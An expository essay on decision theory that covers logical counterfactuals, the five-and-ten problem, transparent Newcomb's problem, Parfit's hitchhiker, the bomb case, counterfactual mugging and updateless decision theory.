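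Soares and Fallenstein still find the "Low" program troubling. They ask what it means to say this program could have chosen "High", and whether a rock with "Low" written on it would count as an agent. They doubt that logical implication is the right way to understand logical counterfactuals.

### The five-and-ten problem

The five-and-ten problem shows how an agent who reasons about herself by proof can make a very bad choice. On the table are a $5 bill and a $10 bill. She may take one, and she cares only about money. *Embedded Agency* gives her this program:

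- Spend a long time looking for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take the five, I get *x*, and if I take the ten, I get *y*".
- If a proof turns up in which *x* is greater than *y*, take the five.
- Otherwise, take the ten.

This procedure always makes her take the five if she searches for long enough, although it looks safe because it seems that no such proof could exist. The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. Under this theorem, a formal system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P.

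Let P be the sentence "if I take the five, I get $5, and if I take the ten, I get $0". The argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose that P is provable. Then the agent will find a proof, given enough time.
2. Since $5 is more than $0, her program makes her take the five.
3. She gets $5, so the first half of P is true.
4. She doesn't take the ten, so the second half begins with a false statement. In standard logic, an "if … then" sentence that begins with a false statement is true whatever comes after it.
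5. Both halves are true, so P is true. This shows that if P is provable, it is true.
6. The agent's formal system can carry out steps 1 to 5 itself. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove P.
7. She finds the proof and takes the five.

The logic is valid. "If I take the ten, I get $0" is true only because she doesn't take the ten, and "if I take the ten, I get a castle" is true for the same reason. Her mistake is to compare her options using sentences of this kind, which *Embedded Agency* calls spurious. Searching for longer doesn't help, because the proof will still be there. Experience doesn't help either, since she never takes the ten and so never learns that it would have brought her $10.

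A TDT agent with the right diagram avoids the spurious proof. The diagram has an arrow from her output to the money she receives, so when she sets her output to "ten", she gets $10. Because the arrow already represents what depends on her choice, she doesn't have to derive it from logic.

### Attempts at repair

The program above treats the two bills differently, since a proof can make the agent take the five but the ten is only her default. She could instead accept any proof about what the two acts bring and choose the better act. Her choice would then depend on which proof she found first. One suggestion in the online discussion *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* is that she would probably find the genuine proof first in a case this simple, but that the risk of finding a spurious one first grows as the universe gets more complicated.

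Another idea is to keep the agent from ever being completely certain what she will do, so that she never has to divide by zero. But the resulting probabilities may still mislead her. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent who will take the best act only if cosmic rays hit her circuits. When she considers taking it, she concludes that her hardware must be damaged and that she ought to pay a large sum to have it reset. An observer who sees her take the act may be right to infer this, but the inference gives her no reason to avoid the act.

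A more successful repair has the agent defy any proof about what she will do. In the comments on *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, one writer calls this the chicken rule: if she proves that she will take the five, she takes the ten. If her logic is consistent, no such proof can exist, because her behavior would refute it. Without a proof that she won't take the ten, she can't use the principle of explosion to show that taking it would bring her nothing. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes the rule as a defense against opponents too, since if an agent goes along with proofs about herself, someone who gives her the right proof can get her to do anything.

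The agent can also look for the act with the best provable outcome, as in Soares and Fallenstein's procedure. She proves that taking the ten gets her $10, and takes it. A commenter in *Cross-posting some comments from the MIRI Blog* considers this a pretty good tool but notes that it fails on the Troll Bridge problem. In that problem, a troll blows up a bridge if the agent crosses it and her logic is inconsistent. She uses Löb's theorem again to prove that the bridge will blow up if she crosses. So she doesn't cross, even if her logic is consistent and the bridge is safe.

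Scott Garrabrant informally conjectured that proof lengths could help identify genuine logical counterfactuals. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* challenges this with another agent whose payoff depends on logic. One action gives the agent 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't, while any other action gives 5. The post uses this setup to construct a statement that meets Garrabrant's condition but intuitively isn't a real consequence of the supposition.

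More recent work hasn't produced an accepted general rule. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a paper on learning agents that are part of the environment they predict, starts from the premise that one can't evaluate a change in an agent's behavior without making assumptions. Classical game theory assumes that the other players' policies stay the same, which can be wrong if the policies are functionally related. The paper therefore builds these relations into the model explicitly, much as one would draw TDT's arrows by hand. Under its definition of equilibrium, mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma.

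Philosophical logicians are also still working on conditionals with impossible antecedents, as in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (2026). In 1997, Daniel Nolan developed an approach that adds impossible worlds to Lewis's possible ones, so that these conditionals are no longer all true. A decision theorist who adopted it would still have to say which impossible worlds are most like ours. The closest world in which a one-boxer's computation returns "both boxes" might be one where the Predictor foresaw this and left box B empty, or one where the Predictor was wrong and box B still contains the million.

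## Choosing after seeing what is in the boxes

The choice between these two worlds matters most when the agent can already see the million. If box B is open and full, she can't simply suppose that it is empty if she takes both boxes, because she can see the money. She has to decide whether to still treat the box as full when she imagines choosing differently.

### Leaving $1,000 in plain view

Yudkowsky quotes Gibbard and Harper's version of Newcomb's problem, in which the subject opens box B first and then decides whether to take the $1,000 as well. Of a million subjects, most found nothing in box B and took the $1,000. Ten thousand (1%) found a million dollars, and only 100 of them also took the $1,000 they could see. The rest explained that they wouldn't be millionaires if they were the sort of people who would take it.

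Gibbard and Harper thought the new millionaires had acted irrationally by the standards of both EDT and CDT. Once someone knows she has the million, taking the thousand can't be evidence against having it. The Arbital article *Transparent Newcomb's Problem* adds that an EDT agent who imagines taking both boxes concludes that the Predictor has made a mistake, not that her eyes are deceiving her. She would therefore take both, and because the Predictor foresees this, she hardly ever sees a full box, whereas she would usually get the million if she couldn't see inside the box before choosing.

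Gibbard and Harper used the case against the "why ain'cha rich?" argument. If the wealth of one-boxers shows that one-boxing is rational, then leaving the visible $1,000 should also be rational, since the people who leave it are the ones who get rich. They found this absurd and concluded that the argument was flawed.

Yudkowsky accepts the conclusion that Gibbard and Harper found absurd. An agent who could bind herself in advance would commit to leaving the thousand, and one who could rewrite her own decision rule would write one that leaves it, so he concludes that any reflectively consistent theory must leave it too. In his view, their sense of absurdity shows only that the choice conflicts with the rules they already follow.

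His example is Abby, whose brain has a bug. Whenever she has exactly four options, she picks the one that comes first alphabetically, so she prefers an eight percent chance of $100 to a ninety percent chance of $10,000. Any other choice feels absurd to her. She can still repair herself by comparing how agents with different rules fare instead of asking how each choice feels.

Abby's case shows that a choice can feel absurd and still be right. But comparing the options in front of her would reveal her mistake, whereas with the two boxes the same kind of comparison favors taking the visible thousand. Someone who agrees with Joyce's Rachel can therefore accept everything Yudkowsky says about Abby and still take both boxes.

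Yudkowsky's claim also goes beyond the problems on which Gloria is unbeatable. Someone who would take both boxes if she saw a full one may never see one, so she doesn't "definitely face" that decision. Strictly, then, the version with visible contents isn't decision-determined, and TDT could fail it without contradicting what he claims for decision-determined problems. It would still fail a test that he thinks a reflectively consistent theory must pass.

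### What the Predictor simulates

In Arbital's statement of the problem, the Predictor fills box B if and only if it predicts that the agent would take only box B *after seeing that it is full*. The simulated agent therefore sees a full box, whatever the real agent sees later. The prediction doesn't depend on how she would react to an empty box.

This precision is necessary because a simpler rule, "fill the box if she will take only one", doesn't work for every agent:

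| On seeing a full box | On seeing an empty box | Forecast that would come true |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one | Takes one | "One box" |
| Takes both | Takes both | "Both boxes" |
| Takes one | Takes both | Either |
| Takes both | Takes one | Neither |

The Predictor cannot follow the simpler rule with the agent in the last row, because she takes both boxes if it fills the box and one if it leaves the box empty. Arbital's rule gives a definite instruction in all four rows because it refers only to the first column.

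Suppose the Predictor is right 99% of the time about that column. Before it examines the agent, her four possible policies are worth:

- one box if full, both if empty: $990,010
- one box in either case: $990,000
- both boxes in either case: $11,000
- both boxes if full, one if empty: $10,010

Any agent who could choose her policy at this stage would choose to leave the thousand when she sees the million. A TDT agent instead conditions on what she observes and then compares her options, which makes her an *updating agent*. Her choice in front of a full box depends on how she combines her observation with surgery.

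### Holding the box fixed

Let *N* be the node for her computation on seeing a full box. The diagram has these arrows:

- *N* → forecast, her act
- forecast → contents of box B
- contents of box B, her act → payoff

Unlike in the ordinary problem, she decides after observing something downstream of *N*, the contents of box B. The TDT procedure has her update on what she knows, set *N* to each option, and recompute everything downstream. It is unclear whether the contents should keep the value she saw or take a new one. Yudkowsky's paper does not give a formal algorithm, which would have settled this, and people who discuss TDT disagree about what it recommends.

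One possibility is to keep the box full throughout. The value of an option *a* is then

Σ P(*o* | do(*N* = *a*), box B is full) × u(*o*)

Once she knows the box is full, her payoff no longer depends on what the Predictor expected. Taking one box gets her $1,000,000 and taking both gets her $1,001,000, so she takes both.

An agent might hold the box's contents fixed because she wants to know what will happen to her, and she knows the box isn't empty, so she couldn't be in a world where it is. But the Predictor expects an agent who reasons this way to take both boxes, so she can expect only $11,000 from the game as a whole. A TDT agent who held the contents fixed would want to replace her rule before the examination, just as a CDT agent would.

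She would also pay not to look. With the box shut, TDT takes one box and expects $990,000. If she can put on a blindfold before the Predictor examines her, it is worth up to $979,000 to her. Yudkowsky calls this kind of preference a terrible sign in a decision theory, and he has an example in which CDT produces it. Suppose a Predictor that is always right fills the box before the choice in 90% of games, and in the other 10% waits to see what the agent does. A CDT agent who doesn't know which kind of game he is in takes one box, because a 10% chance of causing a million is worth more than $1,000. If a friend offers to tell him in advance, he should refuse to listen:

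- If he doesn't know, he always takes one box and gets $1,000,000.
- If he knows, he takes both boxes in 90% of games and gets $1,000, so he averages $100,900.

He would pay up to $899,100 to avoid seeing what is in the boxes. If this counts against CDT, the blindfold also counts against a version of TDT that treats the box's contents as fixed.

### Recomputing the box

The other possibility comes from Pearl's treatment of counterfactuals. Suppose the sidewalk is wet, the sprinkler is on, and someone asks whether the sidewalk would be wet if the sprinkler had been off. Pearl answers in three steps:

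1. Use the observations to learn about background conditions. The sky is clear, so it hasn't rained.
2. Perform surgery. Set the sprinkler to "off".
3. Recompute what lies downstream, keeping the background conditions. The sidewalk comes out dry.

The first step uses the observation that the sidewalk is wet as evidence, but the third step doesn't require the sidewalk to be wet.

To apply this to the boxes, we write the diagram as a set of deterministic functions, as Yudkowsky does with Pearl's diagrams. Each variable depends only on its parents and an *error term*, which stands for everything the diagram leaves out. The relevant error term here is whether the Predictor gets this game right. Together with the agent's output, it determines the contents of box B. Seeing a full box gives the agent evidence about the error term, which she then uses to recompute the contents for each output she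 considers.

Let *r* be her credence, before she looks, that she would take one box on seeing a full one. A full box can come about in two ways. Either she is a one-boxer and the Predictor is right, which has probability 0.99*r*, or she is a two-boxer and the Predictor is wrong, which has probability 0.01(1 − *r*). So

P(Predictor is right | full box) = 0.99*r* / (0.99*r* + 0.01(1 − *r*))

If *r* is 50%, this comes to 99%, the same as before she looked. She then performs surgery:

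- Set *N* to "one box". The box is full if the Predictor is right, so this is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000.
- Set *N* to "both boxes". The box is full only if the Predictor is wrong, so this is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000.

The agent takes one box. According to Arbital, TDT does the same without any updateless feature, because even after seeing a full box, the agent concludes that the box would have been empty if her algorithm had returned "take both boxes". Arbital adds that TDT with updating doesn't in general get the highest score on problems like this. Recomputing makes a difference only when the decision influences what the agent saw.

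The agent knows that she will leave with $1,000,000 if she takes one box and $1,001,000 if she takes both. She still ranks her options by $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both, because she is asking how the whole game would have gone if her computation had returned each answer. A critic can fairly ask why she should care about that when she can already see what is in the boxes.

Yudkowsky's reply to Bob is the best answer. If the agent imagines taking both boxes and finding the million, she has to imagine that the Predictor's model of her gave a different answer from hers. That requires a mistake by the Predictor, and she has no reason to assume one just because she is considering a different option. Recomputing the box's contents for each option keeps her opinion of the Predictor the same, whereas holding them fixed means treating the Predictor as reliable when she considers taking one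 box and as mistaken when she considers taking both.

### When she expects to take both

Recomputing doesn't always favor one box. The result depends on *r*, her prior credence that she is a one-boxer:

| Prior credence in one-boxing | Predictor is right, given a full box | Value of one box | Value of both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| 10% | 91.7% | $916,667 | $84,333 |
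| 1% | 50% | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 0.1% | 9.0% | $90,164 | $910,836 |

The verdict reverses when *r* is very slightly above 1%. An agent who is nearly sure that she would take both boxes treats a full box as a sign that the Predictor has mispredicted her choice. She holds this error fixed and supposes that if she were a one-boxer, the Predictor would have mispredicted that too and left the box empty, so she takes both boxes.

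This makes her expectations self-confirming. An agent who believes that TDT takes one box here has a high *r* and calculates that taking one box is better, while an agent who believes that it takes both has a low *r* and calculates that taking both is better. What TDT recommends in front of a full box therefore depends on what the agent expected of herself. The policies listed earlier don't have this problem, since their values don't depend on *r*.

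The 1% threshold also relies on an assumption about the Predictor's mistakes. A single error term implies that if the Predictor is wrong about someone who two-boxes, it would also have been wrong about her if she had one-boxed. If the two mistakes are instead independent, then with even prior credence one box is worth $999,900 and both are worth $20,900, and the verdict doesn't reverse until *r* falls to about 0.011%. The Predictor is right 99% of the time in both models, so we can't use its track record to choose between them.

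Gibbard and Harper's experiment shows how much the base rate matters. Only about 1% of their subjects would leave the thousand. If the Predictor were 99% accurate about both leavers and takers, it would give full boxes to equal numbers of each. But 99% of the subjects with full boxes left the thousand, so this Predictor must be much more accurate about takers. If nearly everyone with an empty box would have taken the thousand, it misjudged only 100 of about 990,000 takers, or one in ten thousand. An agent who entered the experiment with *r* at 1% could therefore find a full box and conclude, with 99% confidence, that she is someone who leaves the money.

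### What she learns about herself

If the Predictor is never wrong, an agent who sees that the box is full can tell what she will do before she decides. The Predictor fills the box only if her computation returns "one box" on seeing a full one, so she can infer that she will take only that box.

This makes it hard to hold the box fixed. If she sets *N* to "both boxes", a full box has probability zero, so conditioning on it means dividing zero by zero. She could force the box to be full with a second surgery, but that would cut the arrow that distinguishes TDT from CDT. Recomputing is simpler. The Predictor is certainly right, so one box is worth $1,000,000 and both are worth $1,000. Her prior credence doesn't affect these values, provided it wasn't zero.

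Seeing what is in the boxes also weakens Yudkowsky's defense of impossible suppositions, which is that the agent doesn't yet know which of them are impossible. An agent who sees a full box and faces a perfect Predictor already knows that she can't take both boxes. If she considers doing so, she is imagining a world she can see is contradictory, which is what he criticizes Bob for doing. Arbital avoids this problem by stipulating that the Predictor has a good record but could be wrong next time.

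Even a fallible Predictor gives the agent information through the box. Arbital describes a way to exploit this, which it credits to Yudkowsky and Jack LaSota. Suppose the agent has until the end of the day to choose. On seeing a full box, she resolves to take one box if the S&P 500 stock index rises that day and both if it falls. To predict her choice, the Predictor had to predict the market, so a full box is a strong sign that shares will rise. She can borrow money to bet on this, and the forecast could easily be worth more than the million in the box.

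### Seeing an empty box

If she finds box B empty, she can take the $1,000 or leave with nothing. Arbital reports that some people who saw an empty box were indignant, presumably because they believed they would have left the $1,000 if the box had been full. Nobody can check this, since the Predictor's record consists of people who saw a full box and took only that one. According to Arbital, the Predictor did so well in those cases that the people who complained are probably wrong about what they would have done.

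A TDT agent takes both boxes here, whether she holds the contents fixed or recomputes them. The simulation saw a full box and she sees an empty one, so they run the same algorithm but carry out different computations. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point about TDT's successor, whose users can't imagine their decision function returning two different outputs *on the same input*. Here the inputs differ, so the simulation can take one box and the real agent both without contradiction.

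The node for her decision on seeing an empty box therefore has an arrow to her act but none to the forecast. Setting it to "one box" gets her nothing, and setting it to "both boxes" gets her $1,000. The best of the four policies also takes both boxes in this case. It beats taking one box unconditionally by $10 on average, because the Predictor wrongly leaves the box empty for 1% of one-boxers.

The two computations are not always clearly separate. An agent who decides without looking at the boxes does the same relevant calculation in the simulation and in reality, even if the scenes in front of her differ, so her decision would depend on the same node in both. The S&P 500 trick also shows the connection, since an empty box gives her reason to bet on a fall in share prices only if she can be confident that she would have made the same resolution in front of a full one. The diagram needs two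 nodes, but it may also need a link between them, and TDT has no general rule for drawing that link.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

The philosopher Derek Parfit devised a more realistic case with the same structure, in which the predictor is a driver who is good at reading faces. A man's car has broken down in the desert at midnight. He promises to reward the driver for taking him to safety, but only once they arrive. The man can't lie convincingly, and he never does anything that will be worse for him. Paying would be worse for him once he is safe, so the driver can tell that he won't pay and leaves him in the desert.

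Yudkowsky gives the driver a selfish motive. The rescue costs the driver $20 in food and gas, and he wants $100 for it, so he makes $80 if the man pays and loses $20 if the man doesn't. Yudkowsky compares the driver, who isn't judging how the man reasons, to someone choosing between two kinds of closed box, where one kind produces $100 when he carries it out of the desert.

| Newcomb's problem with a visible box | Parfit's hitchhiker |
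|---|---|
| The Predictor | The driver |
| Seeing that box B is full | Standing in town, safe |
| Seeing that box B is empty | Being left in the desert |
| Leaving the $1,000 | Paying the $100 |

The driver has to foresee what the man will do on reaching town, just as the Predictor has to foresee what the agent will do on seeing a full box. According to Arbital, there is no known disagreement among decision theories about this similarity. In town, CDT and EDT agents both keep their $100, because they already know they are safe, and paying would neither make them safe nor give them more evidence that they are.

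A TDT agent's choice again depends on how she uses her observation. Suppose she has been rescued, and being rescued is worth $1,000,000 to her. If she holds her presence in town fixed, paying leaves her with $999,900 and refusing leaves her with $1,000,000, so she refuses. If she recomputes it, with a driver who is right 99% of the time and even prior credence about what she would do, the figures are:

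- pay: 0.99 × $999,900 = $989,901
- refuse: 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000

So she pays. Yudkowsky and Soares count this as a problem on which TDT's successor does better than both CDT and EDT.

The driver doesn't have to be nearly this good at telling whether the man will pay. If being willing to pay raises the man's chance of rescue by just over 0.01 percentage points, the increase is worth more to him than the $100. People blush and stammer, so their intentions do show to some degree. Yudkowsky argues that even such a faint dependence makes CDT calculate the expected utility slightly wrong.

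A selfish driver may still rescue people who won't pay. With $80 to gain and $20 to lose, he should stop for anyone he thinks is more than 20% likely to pay. If he can't tell from travelers' faces whether they will pay, and a quarter of them do, he rescues them all, and the ones who keep their money do best. The argument for paying depends on the traveler's face revealing enough to change the driver's decision.

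A causal decision theorist might also say that people pay to protect their reputations. That is a good reason under CDT if later drivers will hear about it, but it doesn't help a man whose present driver judges him by his expression when nobody else will ever know what happened. Yudkowsky shows how reputation can fail even in repeated games. Suppose an agent will play Newcomb's problem exactly five times. In the fifth round he has no future to protect, so he takes both boxes, and the Predictor, knowing this, leaves the box empty. Taking one box in the fourth round therefore can't win him anything in the fifth, so he takes both in the fourth too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

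Yudkowsky admits that the real-life version isn't strictly decision-determined. People may blush more or less depending on how they reason, and some sincerely believe that they will pay and then don't. Someone who could reliably deceive himself this way would do best, since he would get the ride and keep the money. Yudkowsky calls such problems "decision-contaminated". He still thinks they make a better case than Newcomb's problem for taking predictions into account, because nobody in the story has set out to reward a strange way of thinking.

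### The bomb

Recomputing the observation gives an attractive answer in Parfit's desert but an alarming one in a case from William MacAskill's critique of functional decision theory. An agent must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. Left is free, but she can see a bomb in it and will burn to death if she takes it. A Predictor, now long dead, simulated her and put the bomb in Left if and only if it expected her to take Right. It wrote a note saying that it had predicted Right. Its error rate was one in a trillion trillion. She is the last person in the universe, so her choice affects nobody else.

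MacAskill says that functional decision theory recommends Left, and he thinks this is plainly wrong. If she holds the bomb fixed, TDT agrees with him. Left kills her and Right costs $100. If she recomputes, with even prior credence about which box she would take, it goes like this:

- Set her output to "Right". She pays $100.
- Set her output to "Left". The Predictor almost certainly foresees this and doesn't plant a bomb, so she pays nothing. Her chance of burning is one in a trillion trillion.

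Left comes out better unless she values her life at more than $100 trillion trillion.

Her prior credence matters here too, but it works in the opposite direction. If she sees a full box and expects to take one box, the theory recommends taking one box. If she sees the bomb and is sure enough that she will take Left, she must conclude that the Predictor has made its one mistake and that Left will kill her. If she values her life at $1 billion, the recommendation switches to Right once her credence that she will take Right falls below about 1 in 10¹⁷. Nobody could be that sure of herself in practice, but it is awkward for a theory if becoming completely convinced of its advice would require a person to reject it.

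One reply in defense of Left is that agents who take Left hardly ever see a bomb. Out of a trillion trillion such agents, one burns, and MacAskill describes only that case. The rest save $100 each. Agents who would take Right see the bomb almost every time and pay the $100. Anyone choosing a policy before the Predictor examines her should choose Left, for the same reason that she should choose to leave the $1,000.

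His answer rests on a principle he calls "Guaranteed Payoffs": when an agent is certain what each of her acts will bring, she should choose the act that brings the most. Since she can see the bomb, she isn't gambling on whether it is there, and the savings of other agents are no use to her. This is Rachel's argument, but much stronger, because this agent would lose her life and not just $1,000.

Someone could also question the numbers. No evidence a person could collect would justify more confidence in the Predictor's accuracy than in the bomb in front of her, and it is far more likely that somebody has lied about the Predictor. An actual person would therefore have an excellent reason to take Right. But this objection changes the case, so it doesn't settle what she should do if the stipulations are true.

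The size of the stakes doesn't settle much either, since a one-boxer can raise them too. Yudkowsky imagines a closed box B that may contain a device for saving the Earth from a black hole. He asks causal decision theorists whether they still want to take both boxes, as their theory recommends. High stakes make people care more about the outcome than about the theory, and the bomb example uses the same effect against one-boxers.

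The hitchhiker case is a more useful comparison. Many people want to pay the driver and avoid the bomb, but neither way of handling observations allows both. An agent that holds its observations fixed takes Right and refuses to pay, while one that recomputes them pays and takes Left. The intuition might come from how well each choice fits what the person sees. Paying fits well because the driver probably foresaw it, whereas taking Left in front of a bomb fits very badly because the Predictor almost certainly didn't.

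An agent who favored choices that fit what she observed would pay the driver, leave the $1,000 and take Right. But she would lose $100 in almost every bomb game, so before the Predictor examined her, she would want to follow a different rule. Her rule therefore fails the test of reflective consistency that Yudkowsky relies on to justify leaving the $1,000. Anyone who finds taking Left unacceptable has a reason to doubt that test, and so to doubt one of the main arguments for paying the driver.

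### Could she be the simulation?

One suggested reason for the agent to leave the thousand does not rely on logical dependence. If the Predictor works by simulating her in detail and showing the simulation a full box, the simulation has exactly the experience she is having now, so she can't rule out that she is the simulation.

Let *s* be her credence that she is, and suppose that she wants the real agent to be rich. If she is the simulation, taking one box *causes* the Predictor to fill the real box, which brings the real agent at least $999,000 more than she would otherwise get. If she is the real agent, taking one box costs her $1,000. Even under CDT, she should therefore take one box if

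*s* × $999,000 > (1 − *s*) × $1,000

which holds whenever *s* is above 0.1%.

Her credence should probably be much higher than that. Suppose she gives equal weight to each time someone like her sees a full box, and the Predictor is right 99% of the time. A one-boxer sees a full box once in the simulation and, on average, 0.99 times in reality, so *s* is about 50%. A two-boxer sees a full box once in the simulation and, on average, only 0.01 times in reality, so *s* is about 99%. People disagree about whether to count this way, but any method that puts *s* above 0.1% leads to the same choice.

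This also changes what she learns from a perfect Predictor. If she is the real agent, a full box shows that she will take only one box. But the simulation sees a full box whatever it goes on to do, so as long as she might be the simulation, she doesn't know her decision in advance.

The suggestion that the agent might be the simulation needs assumptions that TDT doesn't. She has to care about the real agent's money, because a simulation that cares only about what happens to itself has no reason to leave the thousand. The simulation also has to be detailed enough to have her experience. In Parfit's hitchhiker, the driver doesn't create a simulation of the man by looking at his face, so the man can't wonder whether he is one. The same is true of an agent whose Predictor reasons about her only in general terms, and TDT is meant to cover both cases.

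The possibility that the agent is the simulation doesn't help much with the bomb either. Suppose the Predictor showed its simulation a bomb and the same note. An agent who would take Left sees a bomb once in the simulation and almost never in reality, so she can be confident that she is the simulation and that taking Left will spare the real agent $100, though she may suffer if burning in a simulation hurts. An agent who would take Right sees a bomb in both places, so she gives herself an even chance of being real and won't risk her life to save $100. Each agent therefore has reasons to do what she was already going to do.

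MacAskill could stipulate that the agent knows she is real, perhaps because of a mark she can see. If the simulation saw the mark too, it gives her no information about whether she is real. Otherwise, she and the simulation had different inputs and ran different computations, so a TDT agent no longer has a clear reason to draw an arrow from her decision to the bomb.

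## Counterfactual mugging and the case for not updating

Recomputing lets a TDT agent leave the visible $1,000 and pay the driver after reaching town, because in both cases her decision helps determine what she sees. Recomputing doesn't help when chance alone determines what she sees. The standard example is counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov described in 2009.

An honest Predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the Predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the Predictor gives her $10,000, but only if it predicts that she would have paid on tails. She knows these rules. The coin has landed tails, and the Predictor is asking for the money. They will never meet again, and nobody else will find out what she does.

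Before the toss, being someone who would pay is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 if the Predictor is never wrong. If it is right 99% of the time, the figures are:

| | Tails | Heads | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would pay | −$100 | $9,900 | $4,900 |
| Would refuse | $0 | $100 | $50 |

If the Predictor is right more than 50.5% of the time, being willing to pay earns more on average than refusing. But the agent knows that the coin landed tails, and in that case refusing leaves it $100 better off.

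### Why a TDT agent refuses

Let *N* be the node for the agent's computation when the Predictor asks her for money. The diagram has these arrows:

- coin → whether the Predictor asks
- *N* → forecast, her answer
- coin, forecast, her answer → payoff

If she holds everything she has observed fixed, the coin stays tails. Paying costs her $100 and refusing costs nothing, so she refuses.

She also refuses if she recomputes everything that depends on *N*. Unlike the contents of the visible box, the coin doesn't depend on *N*, so it still lands tails whichever answer she considers. Setting *N* to "pay" changes the forecast, but the forecast doesn't affect her payoff when the coin lands tails.

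Her expectations about herself make no difference either. The Predictor asks everyone for money on tails, so being asked is not evidence about what she will do, as a full box was. People who disagree about what TDT recommends in front of a full box should therefore agree that it recommends refusing here.

### When she would change her rule

Suppose the same agent can edit her own decision rule and considers the game before she learns how the coin landed. A rule under which she pays is worth $4,900 to her, and her current rule is worth $50, so she would pay up to $4,850 to make the edit. She would pay up to the same amount to have the Predictor take her answer before telling her the result, so she also has a reason to avoid information.

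As in Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent sees a reason to edit his rule only before the Predictor examines him. A TDT agent can still see a reason afterward, because her decision to edit is logically linked to the forecast if the Predictor foresees edits as well as it foresees anything else. This holds even if the coin has already landed and she hasn't heard the result.

| When the agent can edit | CDT agent | TDT agent |
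|---|---|---|
| Before the examination | Adopts a rule of paying | Adopts a rule of paying |
| After the examination, before hearing the result | Keeps the old rule | Adopts a rule of paying |
| After hearing "tails" | Keeps the old rule | Keeps the old rule |

Soares and Fallenstein describe the CDT agent's problem as a drift in what he is optimizing. His preferences stay the same, but he judges each act by what he can still cause, which changes over time. For a TDT agent, this drift happens when she learns something. If she expects more muggings, she will refuse to pay this time and rewrite her rule for the next one.

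She therefore fails the test that CDT fails on Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky recognized this in 2009, when he listed the mugging among the problems he couldn't solve. He thought paying was obviously the only reflectively consistent answer, since an agent who expected many such games would make herself into someone who pays. But he admitted he had no general theory that gives this answer. He wanted the agent to decide as if she didn't know how the coin had landed, but didn't know how to state that formally.

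### Is the problem decision-determined?

Yudkowsky limits his claim that TDT is reflectively consistent to decision-determined problems. In these problems, the mechanism can depend on only one thing about the agent, which is how she makes decisions that she "does definitely face". In counterfactual mugging, when the coin lands heads, the Predictor's payment depends on how she would have answered a request that it never makes. The mugging is therefore not decision-determined by his definition, and a TDT agent can fail it without contradicting his claim.

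The clause this defense relies on also excludes Parfit's hitchhiker and Newcomb's problem with a visible box, so TDT's claim of reflective consistency doesn't cover them either. The defense also leaves a practical problem for anyone designing an agent that can edit itself, because an agent that expects a counterfactual mugging will replace its decision rule no matter how philosophers classify the game.

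We could instead relax the definition of fairness and let the payoff depend on any decision the agent has some chance of facing in the game. The payoff is then f(π, *e*), where π is her policy, a map from observations to acts, and *e* is everything outside her. Counterfactual mugging fits this form, since two agents who would both pay have the same prospects however they reason. It also seems to meet the looser standard of fairness that Yudkowsky and Soares use.

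If the mugging counts as a fair test, TDT fails it. Gloria, the ideal agent who always has the best decision-type, would choose the best policy, which is to pay. A TDT agent would refuse and do worse than Gloria on average, and before the coin toss she would wish she had a different decision rule.

The strict clause was meant to exclude games like the one with the mind reader, who rewards people for being two-boxers in a Newcomb game they may never play. Such games are less of a problem for an agent who chooses policies. If there is a one-in-a-billion chance that the mind reader will make her play, she can adopt a policy of taking both boxes in his game and collect the million. This weakens the case for the clause, and therefore the case for not counting the mugging against TDT.

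### Dai's updateless agent

Wei Dai proposed a solution in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). He saw little hope that Yudkowsky would publish TDT soon, so he combined ideas from the same online discussions into a theory of his own. It later became known as updateless decision theory (UDT). Leaving aside some generality, it works like this:

1. Treat the agent as a program *S*. Its input *X* contains all its memories and everything it senses, and it has to return an output *Y*.
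2. Treat the world as a program that runs *S* at certain points. If the agent isn't sure which program the world is, list the candidates and give each a probability.
3. For each possible *Y*, estimate how the candidate programs would run if *S* returned *Y* on input *X*. This affects every program that runs *S* on *X*, and also programs that run something logically equivalent to *S*.
4. Return the output with the highest expected utility.

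Step 3 uses logical dependence, much as TDT does. Unlike a TDT agent, however, this agent never throws out the candidates that conflict with *X*, so she never raises the probabilities of the rest. She may ignore a candidate if her output makes no difference to it, but only to save effort.

Dai writes the mugging as a short program that takes the coin as its input and starts the agent with $100. (His version swaps heads and tails.) If the Predictor is reliable, an agent who returns "pay" when asked ends up with $0 on tails and $10,100 on heads, or $5,050 on average. If she returns "refuse", she ends up with $100 in both cases. Even when she receives the input "tails", she gives the heads run half the weight, so she pays.

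Dai uses an urn example to show that an agent who doesn't update can still learn from experience. The urn holds five red and five white balls. Someone draws them one by one without putting any back, and before each draw the agent states a probability that the next ball will be red. Her score is the logarithm of the probability she gave to the color that appears, so she does best on average by stating accurate probabilities.

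Her best policy, averaged over every order in which the balls could come out, is to state the fraction of the remaining balls that are red. She says 5/10 at first, 4/9 after one red ball, and 3/8 after two. She never updates, but these are the same probabilities she would get by updating.

The reason is easy to see in symbols. Let *w* be a possible state of the world, and let π(*x*) be the act that policy π prescribes on observation *x*. The value of the policy is

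U(π) = Σ P(*w*) × u(*w*, π)

where the sum runs over all the states. Suppose that what happens in each state depends only on the act the agent performs there. The sum then splits into one part for each observation. For observation *x*, she needs the act *a* that maximizes

Σ P(*w*) × u(*w*, *a*)

where the sum runs only over states in which she observes *x*. Dividing this by the probability of *x* gives her expected utility after updating on *x*. Since this divides the figure for every act by the same positive number, the best act stays the same.

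Updating can therefore give a different answer only if what she does after one observation affects what happens in states where she observes something else. This never happens with the urn, because her answer to a given history affects her score only when that history occurs. In the mugging, her answer on tails affects what the Predictor gives her on heads.

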